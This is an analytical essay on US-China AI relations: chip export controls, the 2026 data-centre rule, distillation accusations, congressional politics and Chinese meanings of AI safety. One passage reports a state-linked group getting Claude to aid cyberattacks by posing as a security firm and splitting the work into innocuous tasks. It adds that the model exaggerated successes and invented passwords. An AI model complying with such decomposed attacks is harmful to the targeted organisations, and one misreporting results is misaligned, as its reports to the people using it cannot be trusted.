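Supporting even a measure that would place almost no burden on AI laboratories, such as a channel for reporting accidents, can be politically risky for an American politician. Since 2022, US policy has mainly aimed to slow Chinese AI by denying China the best chips. An official who proposes working with Beijing on AI safety has to explain why the United States should help a country it is trying to hold back, and much of Congress already distrusts China.

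### Chips for sale and chips for rent

Developers train frontier models on tens of thousands of specialised chips, and American companies, above all Nvidia, design the best ones. Washington uses this advantage through export controls, which forbid or require a licence for the sale of advanced chips and chip-making tools to China. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*, the US government has been trying to strengthen such controls since 2018. Controls aimed specifically at Chinese AI began on 7 October 2022, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips and the machines for making them.

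BIS tightened its chip rules on 17 October 2023 to close gaps that companies had used. The 2022 rule covered chips that had both high processing power and fast links to other chips, so Nvidia designed versions for China that kept most of the power but had slower links. The 2023 rule dropped link speed and judged chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the trillions of operations a chip can do each second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800, more than three times the 4,800 at which the 2023 rule required a licence. BIS said that the two rounds were meant to limit China's ability to buy and make advanced chips "critical for military advantage".

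The Biden administration issued two more sets of rules before it left office. The first, in December 2024, was meant to impair China's ability to make its own advanced chips, according to BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024). The second, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, created a worldwide licensing system for chips and controlled the export of some model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that are needed to run it.

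Under Trump, policy has moved in both directions. His administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. It blocked sales to China of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip, in April 2025 and allowed them again that summer. On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the much stronger H200, with the US government taking a quarter of the proceeds. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January by replacing a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review of licence applications.

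BIS's *News and Updates* lists three conditions on the H200 sales: the exports must not reduce the supply available to American customers, the Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the product. The law firm Pillsbury adds that shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half the number sold for use in the United States. BIS wrote in the Federal Register (2026) that it wanted to keep the buyers' computing capability from overtaking America's. Critics could reply that a government worried about that would not sell the chips at all.

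Chinese companies could also use American chips without buying them. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that as the controls tightened, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose in the ranking of importers of advanced AI chips. Data centres there rented computing time to customers in China. In January 2025 the chip analyst Dylan Patel told ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that Malaysia was adding about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity over a few years, about as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. He said much of it was for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and other Chinese firms.

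The rule of November 2026 deals with this practice. In a statement dated 15 November, BIS (2026) said the rule would stop anyone evading existing restrictions "through remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries". BIS filed the rule for public inspection on 16 November, and it took effect on the 19th. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the text, sets out the main terms:

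- Anyone supplying advanced chips needs a licence if they know that the chips are for a data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. The same applies to companies from Macau and from other countries under a US arms embargo, and to their foreign subsidiaries.
- Data centres that share work as a single system count together, so an operator can't escape by spreading a Chinese customer across several buildings.
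- Data centres that already provide this much computing to such companies have 90 days to get a licence.
- Exports of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a licence whoever the customer is, with an exception for qualifying American companies.

The threshold of 12 million TPP equals about 760 H200 chips, a small fraction of what a frontier model requires. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) relays a similar estimate of 750 from TechCrunch, a technology news site. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. Chinese companies can still get access above the threshold if BIS licenses it, and officials will decide these applications case by case, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

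BIS also claims that its 2023 rule already forbade much of this business, which surprised the companies that had built data centres for it. Morrison Foerster calls the claim contestable. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) describes the new rule as the most significant expansion of controls on advanced computing so far under Trump. The new rule also formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights.

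### How the controls get in the way of safety talks

Americans who favour a hard line on China fear that Beijing will offer cooperation on AI safety and ask for chips in return. Beijing wants an end to American restrictions on chips, and its delegation protested against them at a meeting about AI risk in Geneva in 2024. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese officials wanted Washington to relax its controls on high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, as part of a trade deal.

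Their fear has some basis. On 29 September 2025 BIS extended its blacklist to any company at least half owned by companies already on it. China responded in October with broad new controls on rare earths, metals used in magnets for products ranging from cars to missiles. When Trump and Xi met in Busan at the end of that month, each side agreed to suspend its new measure for a year. Washington had used an export control as a bargaining chip in a trade dispute, after always describing such controls as a matter of national security.

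That doesn't show that an exchange of chips for safety promises is likely. The two governments' September 2026 texts on the AI dialogue and the incident channel do not mention chips, and nobody has shown that Beijing made its agreement to either one depend on them. Beijing may also want American chips less than the hawks assume. In 2025, after Washington had allowed the sale of Nvidia's H20, Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying it, partly to help Chinese chipmakers. The more Beijing wants Chinese companies to rely on Chinese chips, the less it would offer for Nvidia's.

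China can retaliate against export controls, so each new round threatens the rest of the agenda. The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024) records that Beijing quickly responded to the December 2024 rules by restricting exports of critical minerals to American military users. It also banned sales to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in chips, night-vision equipment and ammunition. China later suspended the ban, but the suspension was due to expire in late November 2026. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures against the data-centre rule, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

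The timing of the controls makes this worse. Major rounds tend to fall close to a meeting between the two presidents.

| Round of controls | Nearest meeting of the presidents | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022: AI chips and chip-making tools | Bali, 14 November 2022 | 38 days before |
| 17 October 2023: tighter limits on chips | Woodside, 15 November 2023 | 29 days before |
| 2 December 2024: China's own chip industry | Lima, 16 November 2024 | 16 days after |
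| 29 September 2025: companies owned by blacklisted firms | Busan, 30 October 2025 | 31 days before |
| 16 November 2026: overseas data centres | Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | 3 days before |

Some of this is coincidence. The presidents usually meet at an annual summit in the autumn, so any rule issued then will come out near a meeting. But *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a news report published the day BIS released the data-centre rule, says that Trump often threatens or punishes Beijing over technology ahead of such meetings. He may hope to arrive with something to trade. Chinese officials who have staked their reputations on the talks then have to explain to their superiors why they are still talking.

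### Copying and hacking

US officials and companies also accuse Chinese developers of using distillation to obtain capabilities that the controls keep from them. Distillation is the training of one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends a stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. This costs far less than discovering how to produce such answers independently. Companies openly distill their own large models to make small, cheap versions, but American laboratories object when a competitor distills their models, in breach of their terms of service.

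OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen some evidence that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had distilled its models, but it did not publish that evidence. In February 2026, Anthropic said that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. It attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, about 3.4 million to Moonshot and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek, the company that American politicians mention most. Anthropic said it had identified the companies from internet addresses, account details and patterns in the requests.

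Outsiders cannot check the attribution, because Anthropic holds the logs. Anthropic competes with these companies and has campaigned for strict chip controls, so it has an interest in people believing its account. But it also knows its own customers' traffic better than anyone else, and its account is specific enough that an error would embarrass it. The figures don't show how much the copying helped. Sixteen million exchanges might have improved certain skills a great deal, but nobody has published a comparison of a Chinese model trained with and without those answers.

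Chinese officials have called the accusations groundless. DeepSeek denied copying examples of reasoning from OpenAI's models when scientists reviewed its paper on the R1 model for the journal Nature in 2025. It added that its training data came from the web, which contains plenty of text written by other companies' AI. Some learning from American models is therefore hard to avoid, and even harder to distinguish from copying.

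Distillation could have been a subject for safety talks. Anthropic warned that a copied model may keep the original's dangerous abilities without its safeguards, and Beijing also has reasons to dislike a Chinese model that will help anyone make a weapon. But Washington mostly treats distillation as evidence that China steals, which makes it harder to defend showing Chinese officials anything about how American models work.

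Anthropic also made the best-known accusation of hacking with AI. In November 2025 it reported that a group, which it believed with high confidence was sponsored by the Chinese state, had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The hackers told the model that it was working for a legitimate security company and broke the attack into small tasks that looked harmless. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work and that people stepped in for a handful of decisions.

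The attackers got into only a few of their targets. Claude exaggerated its successes and sometimes invented passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results. Security researchers complained that Anthropic had published neither the victims' names nor the technical traces that would let others confirm the attack or detect the next one. The Chinese government rejected the accusation, as it routinely does, and said that it opposes hacking. Anthropic could read the conversations, so its account of what Claude did is probably reliable, but it did not publish the evidence linking the attack to the Chinese state.

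Fear of AI-enabled hacking also gives both governments a reason to talk. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that high-level concern about AI rose in both countries after April 2026, when Anthropic released Mythos, a model with unprecedented cyberattack abilities. A hawk can conclude from Mythos that China must never get the model, while a supporter of dialogue can conclude that the two governments need a hotline for when somebody misuses it.

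### Trump and his departments

Trump has given his officials very little guidance on how far they may go in cooperating with China on AI. In his Shenzhen speech, Interfax-Ukraine reported, he rejected "globalist" regulation and called AI almost entirely good, but said it had some bad elements that needed very careful handling. He has also said that he does not mind guardrails.

These statements fit together if Trump objects mainly to rules that other countries help to write. In September 2026 he and six technology companies agreed a voluntary accord on safety. CNA (2026) reports that his officials followed up by meeting SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic on 3 December. The companies agreed to hire external auditors and to announce, by the end of the year, a process for ensuring that their models do not get into other systems "in unexpected ways". American companies will therefore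 be checking for the same kind of accident that the incident channel is supposed to cover, but a commitment to report such accidents to Beijing would be harder to defend politically.

Several government departments shape policy on China, and they disagree. In November 2026 BIS, the Commerce bureau that enforces chip controls, announced that its data-centre rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. This was nearly the reverse of the roles one might expect, in which the Treasury would favour selling chips because it looks after trade talks and financial markets, and Commerce would oppose it. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* describes Commerce as scrambling to look tough after reports that it had ignored the smuggling of Nvidia chips to China.

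The quarrel had become public the week before, when Bessent told CNBC that the Treasury and other agencies wanted to put Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer, on a list of companies suspected of smuggling. UA.News' *US tightens controls on AI technology exports* reports that Trump defended the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, and said he understood both sides. Maria Cantwell, a Democratic senator, demanded to know why Lutnick's department had not acted on a classified warning about Megaspeed that it received in May.

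Jensen Huang, the Nvidia chief executive who had argued for easier chip sales to China, resigned on 12 November 2026. *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (Stan, 2026) reports that he agreed to a closed-door interview with three House committees. He faces an unproven allegation of an affair with a Chinese executive whom US intelligence believes to be a spy, which Beijing denies she was.

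Bessent leads the American side of the AI dialogue, and his department also wrote the toughest chip rule of Trump's second term. This may help him at home by making it hard for critics to call him soft on China. It could equally confirm the hawks' fears, since the person with the most influence over the controls is also negotiating with the Chinese. Chinese officials blame divisions in the administration for the latest curbs, according to a Bloomberg report republished by The Straits Times. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told Bloomberg that they now needed to win over the friendlier members of Trump's team. If Beijing tries to do so, Americans who favour safety talks will have to prove that it is not courting them.

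### Congress and the voters

Members of Congress from both parties compete to be tough on China, and on chips they have often been tougher than the president. In January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to chip rentals. That month a House committee approved a bill to let Congress block sales of advanced AI chips to China, with only two members opposed. The Democrats won the midterm elections in November 2026, and William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects them to press the administration to enforce or restore strict controls when the new Congress meets in January 2027.

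Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, has gone furthest in opposing cooperation. On 29 January 2025, two days after alarm over a cheap and capable DeepSeek model cut Nvidia's market value by nearly $600 billion, he introduced the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act. The bill, which Congress has not passed, would ban trade in AI technology between the two countries, American investment in Chinese AI, and AI research by American companies in China or with Chinese partners. A ban that broad could easily cover joint safety work, such as developing a shared test for whether a model can copy itself to another computer.

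Hawley also worries about AI itself. In September 2025 he and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, introduced a bill that would make developers submit their most advanced systems to federal testing, partly to assess the risk of losing control of them. His two bills are evidence against the common hope that politicians who come to fear AI will want to cooperate with China about it. A senator can believe that both AI and China are dangerous and conclude that Americans should deal with them on their own.

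Voters leave politicians some room to cooperate with China. The Pew Research Center found in spring 2025 that 77% of Americans had an unfavourable opinion of China, but that was slightly lower than the year before, and the share who called China an enemy had fallen from 42% to 33%. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs found that year that 53% wanted friendly cooperation and engagement with China, up from 40% in 2024.

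International rules on AI are popular too. In 2024 the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation briefed several thousand registered voters on the arguments for and against various proposals. About three-quarters supported an international agency that could inspect large AI projects, and about four-fifths supported a treaty against weapons that fire on people without human control. Majorities of both parties were in favour. In 2025 Gallup found that 80% of Americans would keep rules for AI safety even if this slowed development.

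Support of this kind is broad but may not be strong. The Maryland voters had heard a fair account of the arguments on both sides, which won't happen in an election campaign. It is also easier to support an international agency than a particular deal with Xi that an opponent has attacked in advertisements. Opponents of a deal need only one example of Chinese theft, while its supporters cannot show that it prevented an accident.

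Trade with China is easier to defend than cooperation on AI because politicians can show voters results such as soybean sales. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, told Ng that farm trade was much easier to advance than AI or chips, and that a farm deal could help Trump in agricultural states after his party's losses in the midterms. No constituency as large as farmers is waiting for an AI incident channel.

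### The sceptics' case

American opponents of talks often fear AI accidents too, but they doubt that talking to the Chinese government will reduce the danger.

One objection is that cooperation could give away sensitive information. Officials who explain how they test a model for dangerous abilities reveal what they look for, and perhaps what they have found. If American models are ahead, the United States has more to give away. A good test for whether a model can break into a power grid would also help a Chinese laboratory measure its progress towards building one that can. The Chinese officials who receive the information answer to the same leadership as the people Washington accuses of hacking and copying. Formal models of an AI race provide some support for this worry, because in some of them a leader takes fewer precautions when it sees its rival close behind.

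Talks may also give China more time, because a government that values a dialogue will be tempted to postpone anything that might upset the other side. Chinese companies can use the delay to stockpile chips or build their own. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that the Trump administration had frozen some new controls to avoid damaging trade talks with Beijing, and the suspension agreed at Busan followed three months later. But BIS released the data-centre rule three days before a summit, and Washington did not withdraw it for the occasion. The evidence for delay comes from trade talks, in which China had rare earths to offer. A dialogue on AI safety gives Beijing much less leverage, unless the two governments merge it with the trade talks, as they did in New York.

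Beijing's record on past commitments also makes cooperation hard to defend. In 2015 Xi and President Barack Obama agreed that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for its companies. In 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said that China had gone well beyond what the two sides agreed. Xi also said in 2015 that China did not intend to militarise the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea, but within a few years China had placed missiles on them. Under the trade deal of 2020, China promised to buy large additional amounts of American goods and services, but the economist Chad Bown calculated that it bought less than 60% of the total it had committed to.

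China's use of crisis lines is just as relevant to an incident channel, because a channel that either government can close in a quarrel may not be open during a crisis. Kurt Campbell, Biden's chief adviser on Asia, complained in 2021 that hotlines to Beijing had rung endlessly "in empty rooms". In February 2023, after American aircraft shot down the Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined to take a call from his American counterpart. China has also cut off talks to punish the United States over unrelated disputes, as it did with nuclear arms control talks in July 2024 because of American arms sales to Taiwan.

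The record is less one-sided than the list suggests. FireEye, an American security company, reported in 2016 that intrusions by groups based in China had fallen sharply, starting about a year before the 2015 agreement. The threat of American sanctions and changes inside China's military probably both contributed. On a generous reading, pressure followed by a deal was a modest success that reduced the theft for a couple of years. The United States has also abandoned commitments, and a Chinese official could fairly argue that American promises last only one presidential term. The United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018 while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying, and Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office.

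The most serious argument against cooperation is that an agreement would, in practice, bind only the United States. American companies can sue over a rule, reporters can expose a secret project, and employees can leak. If Washington agreed to limit the development of AI, the world would soon know whether it had complied. The Chinese government could make the same promise and exempt a military laboratory, and no Chinese newspaper would report it. In a New York Times interview in May 2025, Vice-President JD Vance asked what would happen if the United States paused and China did not. He feared that Americans would end up "enslaved" to Chinese AI.

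This argument against limits on development is hard to answer without some way to check compliance, and the Americans who want such limits generally accept that. It is much weaker against the dialogue and the incident channel, which do not require any laboratory to slow down. The worst likely result is that Washington reports its accidents and Beijing does not, so a rival learns about a few embarrassing failures that American reporters might well have uncovered anyway.

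### The reply from former officials

Americans who defend the talks in public mostly argue that they are useful for watching China, rather than appealing to friendship or the common interests of humanity. Jeannette Chu, the senior export control official at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, told an Asia Society event in San Francisco in July 2026 that dialogue was a matter of "self-preservation". Chow reports that she said talks show Washington where China is going with AI, how it is getting there, and where it has succeeded and failed. A country that refuses to talk, she argued, loses the chance to understand Chinese vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it".

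Chu and the sceptics agree that talks reveal information but disagree about which side learns more. The sceptics treat the openness of American society as a weakness, but here it supports Chu's case. American laboratories publish long reports on what their models can do, the press covers their accidents, and former employees give interviews. Chinese officials can learn much of this without a meeting, so talks add less to Beijing's knowledge than to Washington's. American experts can download and test many Chinese models, but they know much less about how the Chinese government judges the dangers, whom it would call in an emergency, and what has gone wrong in Chinese laboratories. Chinese officials might tell them this in talks.

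How much Washington would learn from talks depends on who Beijing sends. The diplomat who led the Chinese delegation in Geneva was unlikely to reveal much about how Chinese laboratories test their models. Chu's argument would be more convincing with an example of something Washington learned about Chinese AI through talks. The report of her remarks gives none, though any good example might well be classified.

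Her description of the talks as a chance to find and exploit weaknesses may reassure a sceptical senator, but officials in Beijing can also read her remarks, which the Hong Kong-based South China Morning Post reported. If they believe her, they have good reason to send people who know very little to the talks.

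## What does Beijing want from talks on AI, and what does it mean by safety?

American critics of talks with China suspect that Beijing raises AI safety to get something else, and Chinese commentators suspect the same of Washington. Translation causes some of this suspicion, because the Chinese word for safety covers much more than the English one.

### One word for safety and security

English speakers tend to use "safety" for protection against accidents and "security" for protection against enemies, but the ordinary Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both. An official in Beijing who proposes to discuss AI *anquan* could be thinking of a program that has escaped its operators, a foreign spy or a rumour on social media.

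In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, his keynote speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, Xi (2026) used the word *anquan* nine times. The official translators wrote "security" or "secure" seven times, "safety and security" once and "safe" once. Four months later, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi asked Trump in Shenzhen to help guard against AI's "safety risks". He very probably used *anquan* again, though someone who read only the English might think his concern had shifted from spying to accidents.

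China's cybersecurity standards committee set out what officials put under the word in its AI Safety Governance Framework of September 2024. Lin (2025), in *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*, describes a second version, which the government drafted with research organisations and companies and released a year later. The consultancy Asia Growth Partners summarises the first version, whose risks range from biased models to insecure supply chains. Four kinds of risk matter most for the talks:

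- Content and social stability. The Communist Party puts its own hold on power first among national security interests, so officials regard a chatbot that criticises the leadership as unsafe. Ma (2026), in *生成式AI加速演进,新挑战怎么防*, a Global Times report on a cybersecurity meeting in Chengdu, lists "ideological infiltration" alongside model defects and privacy leaks. Draft rules of November 2026 would forbid AI companies to generate content at odds with mainstream values, according to etnet's *國家數據局擬完善數據規則，賦能AI創新發展* (2026).
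- Data. Regulators keep a close hold on "important data", meaning information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety.
- Dependence on foreign technology. The committee warned in 2024 that certain countries might use export restrictions to cut off supplies of chips and software. Under this classification, American chip controls are themselves an AI safety risk.
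- Loss of control. The 2024 framework also mentions, near the end of its list of risks, that AI might one day copy itself, gather resources and try to seize control from people.

When American researchers talk about AI safety, they often mean the last of these, but a Chinese delegation could raise any of the four without changing the subject. The Chinese side's protest about chips at the 2024 Geneva talks on AI risk fit Beijing's definition of safety, though it may have sounded to the Americans like a diversion.

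### Xi's speech in Shanghai

The second of Xi's four points in Shanghai was about risk. He asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, so that AI would be "always under human control". He then said countries should jointly oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and putting one country's security above that of others. An Associated Press report in Fortune (2026) connected this with the American-led restrictions that have kept advanced technology from China. Near the end, Xi said people must keep refining "measures to forestall loss of control".

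That last phrase drew the most attention abroad. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies in Berlin calls it Xi's first known mention of loss-of-control risks specific to AI. In January he had given a similar warning about future technologies in general, at a study session of the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body.

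Arcesati doubts that Xi meant by "control" what alignment researchers mean. These researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and fear that a capable system could work against its operators. In Chinese policy, she writes, "control" can also refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. The day before the speech, the Party's leading theoretical journal published an essay that she reads as favouring a broad idea of human control, in which people keep their judgment and power in an age of intelligent machines.

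The best evidence for a technical reading is Xi's remark that AI may bring "inherent and secondary risks". An inherent risk would arise inside the model, and a secondary one from its use or its effects on society. Arcesati thinks the phrase could reflect worry about flaws in the design of models. But Chinese engineers also use "inherent" for more ordinary faults. At the Chengdu meeting that Ma reported, Wu Jiangxing of the Chinese Academy of Engineering used it for the unavoidable weaknesses of the computers that run AI, such as software vulnerabilities. If Xi borrowed the term from engineers, he may not have been thinking of an AI with goals of its own.

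Chinese diplomats had talked about control for years before Xi did. In 2023 Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, warned the Security Council that AI could become "a runaway wild horse" and said that mankind must be able "to press the stop button at critical moments". His remarks appear in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of statements compiled by MIRI, an American institute that campaigns against building superintelligence. Xi also compared AI to a horse in his speech, but to a "fine steed" that should gallop with both speed and stability.

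In 2026 it was China's top leader who spoke about AI safety, and he gave the subject more prominence than before. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group notes in the DigiChina forum that Chinese leaders used to leave safety to the end of their remarks or mention it briefly in a list. The change matters because Chinese ministries take their priorities from the top leader's words.

### What Beijing has said since 2023

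Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023 at a Beijing forum on the Belt and Road, his programme of infrastructure projects abroad. In July 2024 the Party's Central Committee adopted a decision on reform at its Third Plenum, a meeting that usually sets economic policy for years. The government released its Global AI Governance Action Plan at the Shanghai conference in July 2025, and the newsletter Geopolitechs (2025) published an English text.

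| Text | On control | On foreign restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Initiative, October 2023 | Developers should ensure that AI always remains under human control | Opposition to "exclusive groups" and to unilateral coercion that disrupts supply chains |
| Third Plenum decision, July 2024 | A system for supervising AI *anquan* | A call for industrial supply chains under China's own control |
| Action Plan, July 2025 | AI that is "safe, reliable, controllable" | A call to "reduce and eliminate technological barriers" |
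| Xi's speech, July 2026 | AI "always under human control", and measures against loss of control | Opposition to "overstretching" national security |

Beijing complains about foreign restrictions in all three documents it addressed to other countries. It first demanded human control of AI in 2023, so only the explicit reference to losing control was new in Xi's speech.

The Third Plenum decision is the most revealing of the four because the Party wrote it mainly for its own officials. The drafters put the supervision of AI *anquan* in a passage on public safety, alongside disaster relief and the safety of food and medicine. They put generative AI, which produces text and images, in a separate passage on managing the internet and public opinion. They used "controllable" to describe supply chains that foreigners could not cut off.

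### Equal treatment, chips and the United Nations

Beijing wants Washington to treat it as an equal in deciding what counts as dangerous. Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) reports on a 30 August post by Yuyuantantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster that often signals official thinking. The post said that before any "substantive" talks, the United States had to prove that its AI companies were subject to the same safety, disclosure and audit rules. It also called for all participants to jointly distinguish real threats from commercial competition, and accused Washington of turning its own safety boundaries into "default rules for the entire world".

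Washington did not meet the first condition. The accord Trump signed with American companies in September was voluntary, and Beijing had agreed to the dialogue a few days before the signing. The post therefore looks more like an opening bid than a firm requirement, and Beijing could easily have disowned a social media account if the talks had gone badly.

Beijing also wants relief from chip controls, and Chinese officials connect this to safety by asking what cooperation is worth while the controls last. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute phrases their question in ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026): if Washington wants help with the safety of frontier models while restricting China's access to computing power, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

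Chinese diplomats also want the United Nations to take the lead in governing AI. Every state has one vote in the General Assembly, and many developing countries care more about getting access to AI than about the dangers of the most advanced models. Tanner and colleagues report that organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions before the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July 2026. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The governments' interest in capacity-building suits China, which offers training and cheap models. The United States took part in the dialogue only at working level.

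The 2025 Action Plan called the United Nations "the primary channel" for this work, but in Shanghai Xi spoke only of the UN's "important role". The weaker wording may be accidental, or it may reflect the fact that China had founded its own organisation the day before.

Beijing's aims partly conflict. In June, according to Xinhua's *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation* (2026), foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said AI was "not the exclusive domain of major countries". A private understanding with Washington would give China the equal standing it wants, but the developing countries it claims to champion would have no say in it.

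### Two clubs

Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Laos and Kazakhstan, signed its founding agreement, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The organisation is to be based in Shanghai and promote AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair". China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). A report on the Russian business site Klerk.ru, *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026), gives a later total of 38 signatories.

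No member of the G7 or the European Union was among the original 29, according to *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club*, an opinion article in The Business Times. Xi's offers in Shanghai suggest that he hopes to attract developing countries. Over five years China will provide them with 5,000 places on AI courses, build centres for applying AI with regional groups such as the African Union, and help 30 countries use a Chinese weather-warning system. A government with no AI laboratory of its own can use all of these. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in the DigiChina forum, sees WAICO as a way to push poorer countries towards Chinese technology. She says she won't believe it is gaining real traction until a broader range of countries joins.

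The American counterpart is Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of semiconductors, AI and rare earths among friendly countries. Its founding declaration is not binding. Tanner and colleagues report that ten more partners, including Germany, the Netherlands and the European Union, joined at a summit in June 2026, bringing the total to 24. At the summit, the United States and 34 other countries also signed a statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI.

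Neither group does much about loss of control. Pax Silica exists to protect the supply of hardware and minerals, and WAICO's published aims mention safety only in general terms. Joining one does not rule out joining the other, as Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and signed the WAICO agreement in July.

### Why a slowdown looks like a trap

In an essay published on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a worldwide slowdown in AI development, which he wrote would require cooperation with China. He also wrote that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world", and that Washington should keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China.

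Two days later, a journalist asked foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun about the essay. According to ABC News, he said that all parties should work together on AI and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance. The report does not quote him on whether AI was developing too fast. The Global Times, a Party newspaper, was blunter and called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

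The Chinese suspicion has a logic whatever Amodei's motives are. Suppose the best American model scores 100 on some scale of ability, the best Chinese model scores 90, and each country gains 10 points a year, so that China is a year behind. If both governments agreed to a limit of 5 points a year, the gap would still be 10 points, but China would need two years to reach today's American level. Limiting computing power to present levels would be worse for China, because the United States has about five times as much.

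A ceiling, by contrast, would let China catch up. If nobody may build a model that scores more than 110, the United States reaches the ceiling after one year and China after two, and then they are level. A government that was behind and cared mainly about the race ought to like ceilings and dislike speed limits. Amodei proposed a speed limit and wanted to keep the chip controls as well, which is close to the worst combination for Beijing. But Beijing has not publicly proposed a ceiling, although it would gain from one. That counts against the theory that its talk of safety is a scheme to hold the Americans back, and suggests that it does not want any limits on development.

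Dong Ting, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, makes a more general complaint in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (2026). Dong accepts that frontier models pose real dangers in hacking, biology and chemistry, but objects that the standards for judging those dangers were written mostly by American institutions, for American products. In Dong's view, when Anthropic released its Mythos model to selected institutions in April, access depended more on geopolitical alignment than on safety records. Dong also writes that terms such as "responsible scaling", Anthropic's name for adding safeguards as its models grow more capable, have "quietly doubled as tools of industrial policy". Bloomberg reports that Chinese officials have a more immediate worry, that someone could use Mythos to attack China.

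On the same day as Guo's reply, Trump made the opposite accusation. He called demands for a slowdown part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, according to an updated version of the same wire report, KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

Beijing has since started to justify its own export controls on safety grounds. In October the Commerce Ministry proposed restricting exports of 23 AI technologies, including the weights and source code of the most capable models, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). A spokesperson said the measure would help "ensure that AI remains under human control". The restrictions would apply to models that were trained on important data and either have at least 2 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a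 model) or rank among the world's top ten on measures such as performance, usage and safety.

A model's size is a plausible but crude sign of danger. The ranking is harder to defend on safety grounds, because a model could need a licence for being unusually safe. It makes more sense as a way to keep China's best products from foreign competitors, and Dong accuses Washington of doing the same with American products. The draft exempts open-source technology already in the public domain, so it may have little effect on Chinese companies that publish their models.

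### Safety rules at home

The Chinese leadership may talk about safety because it has come to fear that AI could escape human control, or because the theme makes China look responsible while it recruits members for WAICO and complains about chips. Lu thinks Chinese leaders treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem while those models lagged, and says it remains to be seen whether the shift is "strategic or opportunistic". Both motives would grow stronger as Chinese models approached the frontier, so the timing of the speeches doesn't show which one is behind them. Beijing's demands on its own companies are a better guide, because domestic rules are a burden and impress few foreigners.

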